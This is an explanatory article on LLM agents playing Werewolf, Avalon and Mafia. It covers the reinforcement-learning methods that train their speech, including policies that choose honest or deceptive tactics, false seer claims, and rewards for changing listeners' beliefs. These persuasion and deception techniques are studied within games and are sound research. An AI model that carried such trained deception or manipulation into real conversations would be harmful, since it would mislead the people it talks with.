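# Persuasion by language-model agents in social deduction games, and how reinforcement learning trains it

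## Hidden-role games and the part that speech plays in them

In a social deduction game, players hold hidden roles and must find out, or conceal, who belongs to which side. The best known is Mafia, also known as Werewolf, which Dmitry Davidoff devised in 1986 as a psychology student in Moscow. An informed minority (the mafiosi or werewolves, who know one another) plays against an uninformed majority, most of whom know only their own role. The two sides interact almost entirely by talking, and then they vote.

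Language models can play these games too. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) groups Werewolf with negotiation and Diplomacy as games in which players carry out their strategy through language, unlike poker or auctions, where players mostly act without speaking. Researchers have used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make models better at such games, and lately to make their speech more persuasive. Most of the evidence comes from preprints from 2025 and 2026, and in most experiments models play against other models.

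### Seven-player Werewolf

The rules of Werewolf vary. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which models each speaking turn as a game between a leader and a follower, uses a version with two werewolves, a seer, a guardian and three villagers. The werewolves know each other's roles, while everyone else knows only their own.

The game opens at night. The werewolves agree on one player to kill. The seer picks a living player and learns whether that player is a werewolf. The guardian picks a player to protect, possibly themselves, without knowing whom the werewolves have chosen. If the werewolves chose the protected player, nobody dies.

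In the morning the host announces what happened overnight. Each survivor then speaks once, in a set order. Next, the survivors vote simultaneously, either for another player or for nobody, and the player with the most votes is eliminated, with ties broken at random. The host does not reveal the eliminated player's role, so the village cannot immediately tell whether it eliminated a werewolf. Nights and days alternate until one side wins. The village wins when both werewolves are out, and the werewolves win when there are at least as many of them as other survivors.

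Unless the guardian guesses right and saves someone, the village has to vote out both werewolves before it votes out a single innocent player. The first night leaves two werewolves and four others. If the village then votes out an innocent player, two werewolves and three others remain, and the next night leaves two against two, so the werewolves win. This disadvantage shows in Zhang and colleagues' mixed matches, where agents built on ReAct, a standard prompting method in which the model reasons before it acts, won 79.0% of their games as werewolves and 17.5% on the village side.

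### Avalon and One Night Ultimate Werewolf

Avalon replaces executions with missions. In the five-player version, Merlin and two Servants of Arthur are good, while a Minion of Mordred and the Assassin are evil. The evil players know each other, and Merlin knows who they are. Players take turns as leader. The leader proposes a team for a mission, and everybody votes on it. If a majority rejects the team, the next player leads, but the fifth team proposed in a row goes ahead regardless of the vote. The team members then secretly play "pass" or "fail", and one "fail" is normally enough to make the mission fail.

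Evil wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and evil still wins if the guess is correct. Merlin therefore has to steer the votes without revealing that he has inside knowledge. Evil, the informed side, has a harder time here than in Werewolf, and the same ReAct agents won only 16.0% of their games as evil players.

One Night Ultimate Werewolf has a single night and a single vote. Five players draw from seven role cards, and the remaining two stay in the middle. Zhang and colleagues made sure that exactly one player held the werewolf card. During the night the seer may look at one player's card or at two in the middle, the robber may swap cards with somebody and look at the new one, the troublemaker swaps two other players' cards unseen, and the insomniac checks their own card at the end. A player can change sides overnight without knowing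 it. If the werewolf is among those the group votes out, the village wins, even when innocent players go too. (Under the rules in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025), everybody who ties for the most votes goes.)

### Why a correct deduction can lose

In all three games, the group takes the decisive action. A villager who has worked out who the werewolves are still has only one vote and needs others to vote the same way. The werewolves need help too. They kill on their own at night, but on the first day they usually have two of the six votes and cannot remove anybody unless some of the other players join them or split their votes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a player's success depends on being able to influence what the group does.

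An invented game shows how this goes wrong. Ben, the seer, inspects David on the first night and learns that David is a werewolf. David and his fellow werewolf, Emma, kill a villager, which leaves six players. Anna, the guardian, speaks first and has nothing to report. Ben says that he is the seer and that David is a werewolf. Carla, a villager, asks why a seer would reveal himself so early. David replies that he is the real seer, that he inspected Ben, and that Ben is the werewolf. Emma says she believes David. Felix, the last villager, has now heard two claims of the same form, and only David's has a supporter.

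Anna and Ben vote for David. David, Emma and Felix vote for Ben, and Carla abstains, so Ben is eliminated by three votes to two. Unless Anna protects the right player that night, the werewolves reach parity and win. If Felix had voted for David, David would have been eliminated instead. Everything Ben said was true, and he had the best evidence the game can provide, but Felix couldn't see that evidence. Emma's support for David should have counted for little, since a werewolf's partner can always offer it. But people tend to favour positions that the group seems to support, which psychologists call social proof.

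David's counter-accusation is the obvious reply, and in a small enough game it is the only one. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (2026) analyses games with one mafioso and one detective, the equivalent of the seer. If the detective names the mafioso when three players remain, the mafioso can keep the matter in doubt only by accusing the detective, and the last villager has to choose between them at random. But the false claim is a poor plan for the whole game. If the villagers know to skip their first vote, the mafioso must first guess which of three players is the real detective, so as not to kill them (a 1/3 chance), and then be the one the last villager believes (a 1/2 chance). The mafioso therefore wins with probability 1/6, compared with 2/9 for simply posing as a villager.

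Language models also lose the way Ben did. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) cuts Mafia down to four players and fixes the night actions, so that the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. That leaves a detective who knows the truth, a mafioso who must hide it, and a villager who decides between them. In one game printed in the paper, the detective, Diana, correctly named Bob as the mafioso in the first round, and Bob called the claim suspiciously convenient. Claude Sonnet 4, playing the villager Alice, found Bob's answer defensive and said it was leaning towards believing Diana, but then voted her out.

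Across 14,000 such games with ten models, the best model in the villager's seat, Grok 3 Mini, was right 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing. These are models of 2025 and earlier, so the ranking is no guide to current ones. Costa and Vicente summarise the results in a formula for the mafioso's chance of winning, p:

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The number m is how well the mafioso's model deceives, d is how effectively the detective's model discloses what it knows, and v is how strongly the villager's model responds to the difference between m and d. If v is zero, p is one half. The formula has no term for the detective's knowledge because the detective knows everything in every game. On held-out combinations of models, the formula's squared error was about three quarters lower than that of always guessing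 one half, although the fit was worse where the mafioso was a strong favourite.

### How a language model plays a seat

A program runs the game and sends the model a prompt whenever its player has to act. The prompt contains the rules, the player's name and secret role, and the history of the game as that player has seen it. In Costa and Vicente's set-up, the model's reply in the discussion must begin with a message in quotation marks, which the program cuts off at 200 characters and shows to everybody. A vote must begin with a player's name. If the program cannot find a valid name there, it casts a random vote, so a formatting error can be mistaken for bad judgement in the final count.

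An agent is the model with its prompts and memory, playing as one player. The model retains nothing between calls unless the program includes it in the next prompt, and including every word gets slow and expensive in a long game. The system in *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (2026) therefore has the model summarise each player's claims from that day, and later uses the summary to choose votes and night attacks as well as to generate dialogue.

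Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, let the agent decide whether to speak, in a format that allows each player four utterances a day. After each new message, the agent retrieves its most relevant strategy notes and earlier thoughts, then drafts several new thoughts. A model scores these drafts from 1 to 5. When nobody in particular is due to speak, the agent speaks if its best draft scores at least 4.0. If the group is waiting for somebody else, the agent interrupts only if its best draft scores at least 4.3.

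None of this requires training, but describing training requires a few more terms. A *policy* is the rule that maps a situation to an action or an utterance. In a language model, the policy is the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, changing its weights to suit a particular task. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, the program gives each one a numerical score called the *reward*, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *self-play*, the models fill every seat in the practice games.

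Long before game-playing programs used language, AlphaGo combined a learned policy with search and self-play, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*. A Go program only has to choose among legal moves, whereas a Werewolf player can say anything. One way to handle this wider choice is to leave the language model unchanged and train a smaller model alongside it. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), the language model proposes possible actions, including speech, and a separately trained policy corrects the language model's habitual preferences among them.

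### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Persuasion* means changing what others believe or do through what one says, whether truthfully or not. Suppose Carla survives to the next day and says, "Emma has defended David twice and never given a reason. Think about that before you vote." If that is true, she is offering evidence that the others can check against their memory of the discussion, and it counts as persuasion if it changes what they believe or how they vote.

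*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits the listener's judgement. *AIWolfDial 2025* (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), a report on an annual contest for Werewolf programs, describes an entry with a function for arousing anxiety or doubt about a chosen player just before the vote. The report gives an example of this tactic from human play, which runs roughly: "It's odd that you don't suspect him. Are you a werewolf yourself?" That line need not contain a false statement. It gives the listener a motive to join the accusation, to escape suspicion, but no reason to think the accusation is correct.

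*Deception* is causing, or trying to cause, someone to believe something the speaker thinks is false. David's "I am the seer" is the standard case. The agent that Tanaka and colleagues built also falsely claims to be the seer when it plays the possessed, a human who sides with the werewolves in some versions of the game. The model supplies the wording, but the designers planned the deception. They wrote a guideline for a false seer claim and weighted it so heavily that the agent almost always retrieves it.

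One remark can fall under more than one of these headings. David's lie also persuaded Felix, but it would have been deception even if nobody had believed it. A werewolf who truthfully says "I voted with the majority yesterday" may also be deceiving people. Whether a language model *holds* anything to be false is disputed, but the games allow a workable test, which is to compare what the model says with what its prompt told it. For example, a model whose prompt gave it the role of werewolf may tell the other players that it is the seer.

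### Why researchers use these games

Outside a game, researchers often struggle to establish whether a speaker lied, or whether a listener acted differently because of what someone said. In Werewolf, the experimenter knows every player's role. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* uses the known state of the game to label players' statements as true or false, and *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) uses the revealed roles to judge decisions that nobody could fairly assess at the time. The same paper warns that the final win rate is a noisy measure, because the result of a single game depends on many things besides one player's skill.

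Votes are a closer record of influence, and a program can replay them. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) saved the state of 30 games at the start of each day. Each game had two werewolves, a seer, a guard and three villagers. They then had a model reword one player's messages to make the language simpler, richer, blunter or more polite, while trying to keep the content the same, and ran the day again. Even without rewording, 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from the original game, because the model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt, so any effect of wording has to exceed that noise. Simpler or richer language changed about 4 percentage points more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but no effect on votes was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the other players' trust in the speaker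 did not change. These results are a reason to be cautious about claims that wording alone wins votes, though Li and colleagues were not trying to make the messages more persuasive and deliberately kept new arguments out.

Free conversation is fairly new to this research. The AIWolf contest, which began in 2014, had a division in which programs exchanged messages in a fixed protocol. *RLupus* (2021) describes the protocol's sentences as combinations of six kinds of word, including a subject, a target and one of 15 verbs, each with a meaning set in advance. In February 2023, *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023) still reported no published agent that understood ordinary language and played in it. By September, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, had language models playing Werewolf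 in free conversation with no extra training.

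## Training agents to choose what to say

The language models that played Werewolf in 2023 without extra training had habits that an opponent could exploit. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* first demonstrates this with rock-paper-scissors. The researchers asked GPT-4 to work out the best strategy and choose a move. In all 100 games, GPT-4 concluded that it should play each move a third of the time, but it chose Rock too often. An opponent who always played Paper would have won more games than they lost.

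The same thing happened in Werewolf. On the first night the werewolves know nothing about the other players, so they should kill at random, but an agent that relied on prompting alone tended to kill Player 0, whom the doctor (also called the guardian) could protect. When two players claimed to be the seer, a prompted villager abstained 69% of the time, although at least one of them had to be lying.

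Between 2023 and early 2025, several groups tried to correct such habits by using reinforcement learning to train a small policy that chose the move, and a language model to put the move into words. The precedent was Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for the negotiation game Diplomacy. Its planning module chose actions, and its language model wrote messages to match them. Speech in Werewolf has no fixed list of moves, so each group first had to decide what options the policy would choose from.

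### Choosing among three drafts

The simplest method is to have the agent choose from a handwritten list of moves. For comparison, the paper with the rock-paper-scissors test includes an agent with 13 fixed moves, such as claiming to be the seer or targeting Player 3. When other players accuse a werewolf's partner, the werewolf can defend the partner, change the subject or join the accusation, but none of the 13 moves reliably produces any of these responses.

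Their own agent therefore has the language model write the options during the game. The model first sorts the record into facts, probable truths and probable deceptions, and guesses each player's role. It then drafts three statements one at a time, under instructions to make each strategically different from the ones before it. In one example, a werewolf suspects that Player 1 is the seer. In the first draft, the werewolf claims to be the seer and accuses Player 1. In the second, it casts suspicion on Players 2 and 3, and in the third, it proposes to listen for now.

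An embedding model converts the game record and each draft into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. A small network then uses these numbers to compare each draft with the situation, and is more likely to choose a draft that matches it well. Training changes what counts as a good match. The same network also chooses votes and night moves.

The reward was 100 points for a win and −100 for a loss, with small extra rewards during the game, such as one point for voting for a werewolf. In each training game, the current policy played four seats, and agents from a pool played the other three. The pool began with six prompted agents, including a "quiet follower" and an "aggressive accuser", and the researchers gradually added earlier versions of the policy.

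Training changed the habits. The werewolves' first kill became almost random, and the doctor protected itself on the first night 94% of the time, up from 62%. Protecting itself is the better choice because anyone else might be a werewolf. As villagers against trained werewolves, the trained agents won 30% of their games, compared with 27% for the agent with 13 fixed moves and 16% for ReAct. The trained agents won only 6% when the researchers stopped them from speaking.

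Speech clearly matters, but it is less clear that the agents had learned to choose it well. In one test, the policy still chose votes and night moves, but the language model produced only one statement, so the policy had no choice of what to say. This agent won 28% of its games on the village side and 66% as werewolves, compared with 30% and 70% for the full agent. The reported margins of error are three to five points, so the difference could be noise. With no policy, the win rates fell to 22% and 61%. More than half of the gain from the policy therefore came from choosing votes and night moves.

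The researchers also recruited 160 people, who knew which players were AI agents. In one part of the experiment, six people played with a seventh player, who was the trained agent, a prompted agent or another person:

| Seventh player | Wins on the village side | Wins as a werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted agent | 29% | 54% |
| Trained agent | 36% | 67% |
| Person | 38% | 66% |

Each figure comes from 100 games, with margins of five to eight points. The paper calls this human-level play, but the participants only had to be adults fluent in English, and an agent could win despite playing badly. In one game printed in the paper, an AI doctor accepted a werewolf's claim to be the seer, voted for an innocent villager and then protected the werewolf overnight. One human player said the two were on the same side "or just stupid". The other players had already voted out the first werewolf without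 the doctor's help, and the village won, so the AI doctor won too.

### The Thinker module

In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used recordings of about 18,800 games people played on an online platform. They used a nine-player version with three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a witch (who has one healing potion and one poison) and a hunter (who can usually shoot somebody when eliminated).

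Their system has three parts. The Listener, a language model, summarises each speech and converts it into a grid with a row for each player and columns for attributes such as claimed roles, inspections and voting intentions. The Thinker, a much smaller network, takes these grids and the state of the game as input. It chooses votes and night moves, and when its player has to speak, it fills in a grid of the same kind. A werewolf's grid might show that Player 3 (the speaker) is the seer, that Player 9 is good and that Player 8 is a werewolf. The Presenter, also a language model, turns the grid into a speech. The Listener then converts that speech back into a grid, and if this contradicts the Thinker's grid, the Presenter generates another speech.

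The set of possible actions is fixed but vast, because the Thinker decides each cell separately and the cells combine to form a speech.

Wu and colleagues trained the Thinker partly to imitate the human games and partly by self-play, using Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update. On average, the latest version played three of the nine seats, and versions from the last 500 saved played the rest. During self-play, players sent their grids directly to one another instead of speaking, as if the others had already heard and summarised a speech. This made training much faster, but self-play never exposed the Thinker to the effect of actual words.

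Werewolves gained or lost four points for the result, and the village side two. The designers also rewarded speech they considered good. For example, a seer earned two points for announcing the role, and a village player earned two for correctly naming a werewolf. Werewolves earned more when village players came to view them more favorably, an early example of rewarding agents for changing others' beliefs. When the designers reduced the weight on imitation to zero, the werewolves stopped claiming to be the seer and posed as villagers instead. This fits the analysis of Mafia with one mafioso, in which the false claim was also the worse plan. The designers wanted to keep the tactic, so they retained a little imitation.

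In about 600 games among AI agents, GPT-3.5 won 47.4% with the Thinker and 36.7% without it. In another set, GPT-4 won 41.1% with it and 37.9% without. Some of the benefit came from avoiding blunders. Human judges found an obvious error, such as a player announcing "I am a Werewolf", in a third of the speeches GPT-4 wrote as a werewolf without the Thinker's grid and in about 4% with it.

Wu and colleagues also ran 200 games in which one of 13 people joined eight agents. The people won 40.5% of the time, and GPT-4 with the Thinker won 46.9%. The AI werewolves still often seemed suspicious to the people because they tended to act as a group, for example by all voting for the same player.

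In a variant modelled on candidate selection, GPT-4 proposed three grids and the Thinker only picked one. This variant won 47.8% of its games, against 53.5% for the full system. However, it was trained on only 1,000 recorded games and without self-play, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing among proposed grids.

### A policy for discussion tactics

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, began with a calculation about why discussion matters. They took a tiny game of One Night Ultimate Werewolf with two werewolves and a robber. Let α be the probability that the werewolves, after the discussion, assign to the robber having swapped cards with nobody. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the robber's expected result in equilibrium (where no player can gain by changing strategy alone) is

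1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²)

This equilibrium requires α to lie between 1/4 and 1/2. The robber's expected payoff is 0.25 at α = 1/3 and 1, a certain win, at α = 1/2. The formula includes the werewolves' belief about what the robber did at night, but not what the robber actually did. The robber can change that belief by talking.

For the full game, Jin and colleagues gave the policy six tactics: offering evidence, accusing somebody, and defending oneself or another player, each done either honestly or deceptively. "Honest" means consistent with what the speaker knows or believes. The language model first generates beliefs about every player's role, then the policy picks a tactic, and the language model writes a speech that follows it.

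Calling a language model at every training step was too slow, so the policy learned from logs of games GPT-4 had already played instead of playing against live opponents. The method, conservative Q-learning, estimates the eventual reward from using each tactic in a given situation, and lowers its estimates for tactics that rarely or never appear in the logs for similar situations. The only reward was the result of the game.

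Jin and colleagues then tested the policy in one seat of a five-player game, with Google's Gemini writing the speeches. When Gemini also played the other seats, the agent won 70% of its games with the policy choosing the tactic, 62% with Gemini choosing it, 37% with random tactics and 40% with no tactic. Against GPT-4, the corresponding figures were 50%, 37%, 32% and 32%. Naming a tactic seems to have helped only when it was chosen well. But each figure is based on 30 games, so the difference between 70% and 62% is two or three games.

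### Finding the moves by clustering

Jin and colleagues called their hand-made list a major limitation and suggested extracting tactics from game logs automatically. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with a method called latent space policy optimization, which repeats three steps.

In the first step, a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, plays 1,000 games against itself. An embedding model converts every statement into numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm groups similar statements within each role. Werewolves start with three clusters and every other role starts with two, and each repetition adds one.

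The second step replaces each speech with the number of its cluster. A werewolf no longer says a sentence but plays move 1, 2 or 3. This makes the game small enough for counterfactual regret minimization, a method that researchers had used to build strong poker programs. For each move *a*, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much better the player would have done with that move than with the current strategy σ:

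Rₜ(a) = Rₜ₋₁(a) + u(a) − u(σ)

Here u is the payoff when the other players' strategies stay the same. It is mainly 300 points for a win and −300 for a loss. The player then chooses each move with probability proportional to its total, ignoring moves with negative totals. If claiming to be the seer has a total of 30, defending the partner 10 and posing as a villager −20, the werewolf claims to be the seer three quarters of the time and defends the partner one quarter of the time. Because there are too many situations to list, a neural network estimates the totals.

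In the third step, Xu and colleagues fine-tune the language model itself, whereas the policy in the other three designs can work with an untrained one. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization, takes pairs of texts and makes the model more likely to produce the preferred one. They choose the preferred statement using the totals from the second step. They write that the statement with the lower total is preferred, which conflicts with their formula, where a high total marks a move worth making more often. The fine-tuned model then plays new games, which supply new clusters.

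At first, one cluster of werewolf statements consisted of players accidentally revealing that they were werewolves. That cluster disappeared in later rounds, and new ones contained defences of the partner and false claims to be the seer, with invented inspection results. Over three rounds, the agent's win rate against its final version rose from 54% to 73% when playing as the werewolves and from 18% to 27% when playing as the village.

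The comparison with older systems is less decisive. Averaged over both sides, the candidate-selection agent won 47% of its games against the new agent, an agent with 13 fixed moves won 44%, and ReAct won 38%. The new agent's score of 50% is what any agent gets against itself. The 47% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the new agent may be no better than the candidate-selection agent from 2023. The paper reports no games against people.

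### Two wordings, one move

When an agent chooses from a finite set of moves, a reinforcement learning algorithm can compare them and favour those that lead to higher rewards, even if the language model would seldom make them unprompted. The trained policy can also work with a different language model. The candidate-selection policy, trained with GPT-3.5, raised GPT-4's win rate from 23% to 35% without further training.

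The drawback is that different speeches can count as the same move. Ben, the seer in the invented game, has found that David is a werewolf. He could say, "I'm the seer. I inspected David last night and he's a werewolf. Vote for him." Or he could say, "I'm the seer, and David is a werewolf. I'm telling you now because I may be dead tomorrow. He'll probably claim to be the seer too, so if anyone backs him, ask them why." The second speech prepares Felix, the undecided villager, for David's counter-claim and Emma's support for it.

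The Thinker's grid would be essentially the same for both, showing that Ben is the seer, that he inspected David, and that David is a werewolf. Both count as honest evidence in Jin and colleagues' scheme. Since there are only two seer clusters, roughly "stay quiet" and "reveal", both would probably fall in the same one.

Suppose the first version convinces Felix 40% of the time and the second 60%, and the language model writes the first version nine times out of ten. The algorithm then treats both as a single move that works 42% of the time. It can learn whether Ben should reveal what he knows, but not that he should use the second version. Fine-tuning on clusters doesn't help, because two statements in one cluster have the same total, so neither is preferred. Candidate selection could tell the two apart because their embeddings differ, but the model is prompted for drafts with different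 strategies, so both versions would rarely be among the candidates.

How much this hurts an agent's play depends on how much wording matters. Li and colleagues found no significant effect of style on votes, but Ben's second version also adds reasons, which their experiment left out. In later work, Zhang and colleagues train a small model to reword what an agent was about to say.

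## A speaking turn as a leader-follower game

Training a model to prefer Ben's second speech to his first requires a score that is quicker to obtain and less noisy than the result of the game. Zhang and colleagues (Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026) score a speech by how the next speaker is likely to reply. They justify this with Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of competition between firms.

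### Stackelberg's duopoly

Two firms sell the same product. The price is 12 minus their total output. Production costs nothing, so a firm's profit is the price times the number of units it makes.

Suppose that both firms choose their output at the same moment. If firm 2 expects firm 1 to make q₁ units, its profit from making q₂ units is (12 − q₁ − q₂) × q₂, which is highest at

q₂ = 6 − q₁/2

Firm 1 reasons the same way about firm 2. The only outputs at which neither firm would want to change are 4 and 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

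Now let firm 1 choose first, with firm 2 watching. Firm 1 can use the formula above to predict firm 2's answer to any output, and can put that answer into its own profit:

(12 − q₁ − (6 − q₁/2)) × q₁ = 6q₁ − q₁²/2

Firm 1's profit is highest at q₁ = 6. Firm 2 then makes 3 units and the price falls to 3, so firm 1, the leader, earns 18 and firm 2, the follower, earns 9. Montagnana, in *Oligopoly Notes*, derives the general result for any price that falls in a straight line as output rises. By those formulas, the leader always earns an eighth more than it would if both firms chose at the same time, and the follower earns 44% less.

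To earn the extra profit, the leader needs foresight as well as the first move. Montagnana shows this by having the leader make the same 4 units as before. The follower also makes 4, and each firm earns 16 again.

The leader must also be committed to its move. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1 would prefer to cut its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25. If firm 2 thought that firm 1 could still do this, it would not settle for 3, and the two firms would end up back at 4 and 4. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) therefore states that the leader must be unable to back out and that the follower must see the leader's move before answering. Announcing a move is not enough if the leader would gain by doing something else afterwards.

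### From output to utterances

Zhang and colleagues treat every speaking turn as a small game of this kind. The current speaker leads with an utterance, and the next speaker follows with a reply. The leader is committed to the utterance because they can't take it back after hearing the reply, and they use foresight by predicting that reply. Firm 2 has one best output, but a player might answer the same words in many ways, through faulty reasoning, missing information or chance, so the prediction is a probability distribution.

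What the speaker really wants is to win. For a player who speaks at turn t, with k players still to speak before the group acts, Zhang and colleagues write the value of the position as

Vₜ(sₜ) = E[ Vₜ(sₜ₊ₖ₊₁) | uₜ ]

Here V is the speaker's probability of winning from a given state of the game, s is the state, and u is the utterance. E is the average over all the possible outcomes of the k replies and the action the group then takes, such as a vote. The best utterance maximizes this average.

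No program can compute that average exactly, because each reply could be almost any text and depends on the ones before it. The utterance affects the next speaker's reply, which affects the one after it, and so on until the vote. Zhang and colleagues optimise only the influence on the next speaker, which they argue is "the first-order approximation of this complex dependency chain".

Calling this a first-order approximation overstates the rigor of the argument. In mathematics, a first-order approximation keeps the part of an effect that dominates when changes are small, and the error can usually be estimated. This argument has no derivation or error estimate, and nothing guarantees that the first reply matters most. The reasons for focusing on that reply are psychological. A follower who agrees makes the position look popular, which is the social proof that helped David against Ben. People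 also tend to stick to a position they have taken in public, so winning an ally early may be worth more than one player's support.

### Choosing between speeches

In the invented game, Ben speaks second and Carla speaks after him. He is choosing between the short speech, which names David and asks for votes, and the longer one, which also warns of David's counter-claim. All the numbers here are made up.

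| Carla's reply | Ben's chance of winning after it | Probability after the short speech | Probability after the longer speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Ben | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Takes no side | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Doubts Ben | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The short speech is worth 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. The longer one is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.46, so Ben should give the longer one.

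Without figures for the chance of winning, Zhang and colleagues have a language model write three replies that would help the speaker and three that would hurt. The training reward favours utterances that make the helpful replies more likely relative to the harmful ones.

Both versions assume that once Carla has replied, it no longer matters which speech Ben gave. Suppose Ben has a third option, which is to flatter Carla by calling her the only clear thinker in the group. She then supports him with probability 0.7, takes no side with probability 0.2 and doubts him with probability 0.1. Using the winning chances in the table, this speech is worth 0.52, more than either of the other two.

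But Felix hears the flattery as well. If it makes him suspicious, Ben's chances after Carla's three replies might fall to 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15, and the speech would be worth only 0.39. The training method would not account for this, because the language model picks the helpful and harmful replies based on the state of the game before Ben has spoken. A speech can therefore get a high score for persuading the next speaker even if it alienates the other players.

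### A follower with no payoff

Firm 2 makes 3 units because 3 units earn it the most. The outcome is an equilibrium because each firm does as well as it can given the order of play. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the follower does not maximise anything. It is a language model with frozen weights that receives the next speaker's role and the conversation so far, and outputs the probability of each reply. Since the prompt describes that player's role and strategy, the likely replies may well serve the player's interests, but no step of the calculation checks that they do. Training therefore pushes the speaker towards a best response to one fixed model of the listener and does not compute an equilibrium.

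The difference matters when a real listener doesn't respond as predicted. If firm 1 makes 6 units expecting firm 2 to make 3, and firm 2 makes 5, the price drops to 1 and firm 1 earns 6 instead of 18. Firm 1 has some protection because firm 2 has a good reason not to make 5, since it would earn only 5 instead of 9. Ben has no such protection if the model is wrong about Carla.

A follower can also take advantage of being predicted. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) points out that a leader needs the follower's payoffs to work out the best commitment, so a follower who misrepresents those payoffs can change what the leader does. If firm 2 could convince firm 1 that it would make 6 units whatever firm 1 did, firm 1's best output would be 3, and the two firms' profits would swap. A Werewolf player might do something similar by fiercely attacking anyone who accuses him, until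 the others learn not to accuse him. A listener model with frozen weights can't discover that tactic during training, so the speaker gets no practice against listeners who use it.

### Everybody votes

The next speaker has only one vote. In the invented game, the next speaker was Carla, who abstained, and Felix decided the result. The last speaker of the day has no follower before the vote, even though the others vote soon after hearing that player.

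A simpler game provides some evidence that influence depends on the whole table. In *Who's the Impostor*, Fu ran 90,720 four-player games with nine models. Three players received the same secret word, and the fourth, the impostor, received a related one. They all described their words, then voted on who the impostor was. A player's position in the network of votes best explained their influence. More central players also formed coalitions more efficiently, with a correlation of about 0.87. This correlation can't establish that the players' words caused their influence, but it concerns a pattern of votes that can't be seen in any single reply.

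An Avalon example from Zhang and colleagues shows that a friendly reply can mean little. Player 3, the Minion of Mordred, wants the others to approve a mission team that includes him. His first draft mostly asks for their trust. The trained model rewrites it to argue that evil will win by stalling the group if they keep rejecting untested players, and that they will learn something from sending him whether the mission passes or fails. Player 4 speaks next and says this reasoning has convinced him.

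But Player 4 is the Assassin, Player 3's partner on the evil side, and had good reason to back him whatever he said. The commentary praises the speech for putting pressure on Player 5, a loyal servant whose vote was worth winning. The printed speech never mentions Player 5, and the example ends before Player 5 answers. Player 4's support might still sway Player 5, as Emma's swayed Felix, but Player 4's reply alone is not evidence that the speech persuaded anyone.

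### Who speaks next, and when

In Zhang and colleagues' games, the speaking order is set in advance, so a speaker knows who will reply. Many other formats choose speakers differently. In the turn-based track of the 2026 AIWolfDial contest, the server draws a random order for each round of speeches. In *Werewolf Arena* (2024), as Tanaka and colleagues describe it, agents bid for the right to speak. In *Time to Talk* (2025), one part of the agent decides whether to speak and another writes the message.

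A speaker in such a game would have to consider every player who might reply, weighted by how likely each is to speak next. The speaker's wording can change those odds. The agent that Tanaka and colleagues built always speaks when it judges that the others expect it to, so asking it a question more or less makes it the follower. Players can also choose to stay silent, which they couldn't do if each had to speak exactly once a day. If Ben accuses David and David says nothing, the others will infer something from his silence.

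In live conversation, the next message may not be a reply. Tanaka and colleagues print part of a game in which Shion asks George, a werewolf, why he thinks a seer's accusation is false. In a message that appears 0.2 seconds later, George instead asks another player, Mio, to go over her reasons for trusting the seer. George's model had written this message before it saw Shion's question, so the apparent dodge was not deliberate. The exchange therefore doesn't meet Conitzer's requirement that the follower see the leader's move. In this exchange, the two players were like firms choosing their output at the same time.

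Getting the timing right is hard in itself. Tanaka and colleagues had ten people watch replays of 60 games, half played by agents that scored their own thoughts before deciding whether to speak and half by agents with a simpler rule. The simpler agents always answered when addressed, stayed silent while others were waiting for somebody else (apart from a fallback to prevent stalls), and otherwise spoke with a probability of 0.3. The viewers rated the timing of the thought-scoring agents at 3.9 out of 7 and that of the simpler ones at 3.3, but none of the six differences measured, including this one, was statistically significant. Four viewers found the simpler agents' games more natural, three chose the thought-scoring agents' games and three saw no difference. The most frequent complaint about the thought-scoring agents was that they didn't answer questions. Delay is the probable cause,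 since they made five language-model calls per decision and the simpler agents made two.

### When listeners expect to be lied to

Economists have long studied conversations in which one side knows something and the other side has to act. In their models, the listener also knows that the speaker has an interest in the outcome, and so discounts what the speaker says. This discounting matters a great deal in Werewolf.

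Cheap talk is communication that doesn't directly affect payoffs and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows the truth and a receiver whose action affects them both. Under the paper's assumptions, the sender in equilibrium reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

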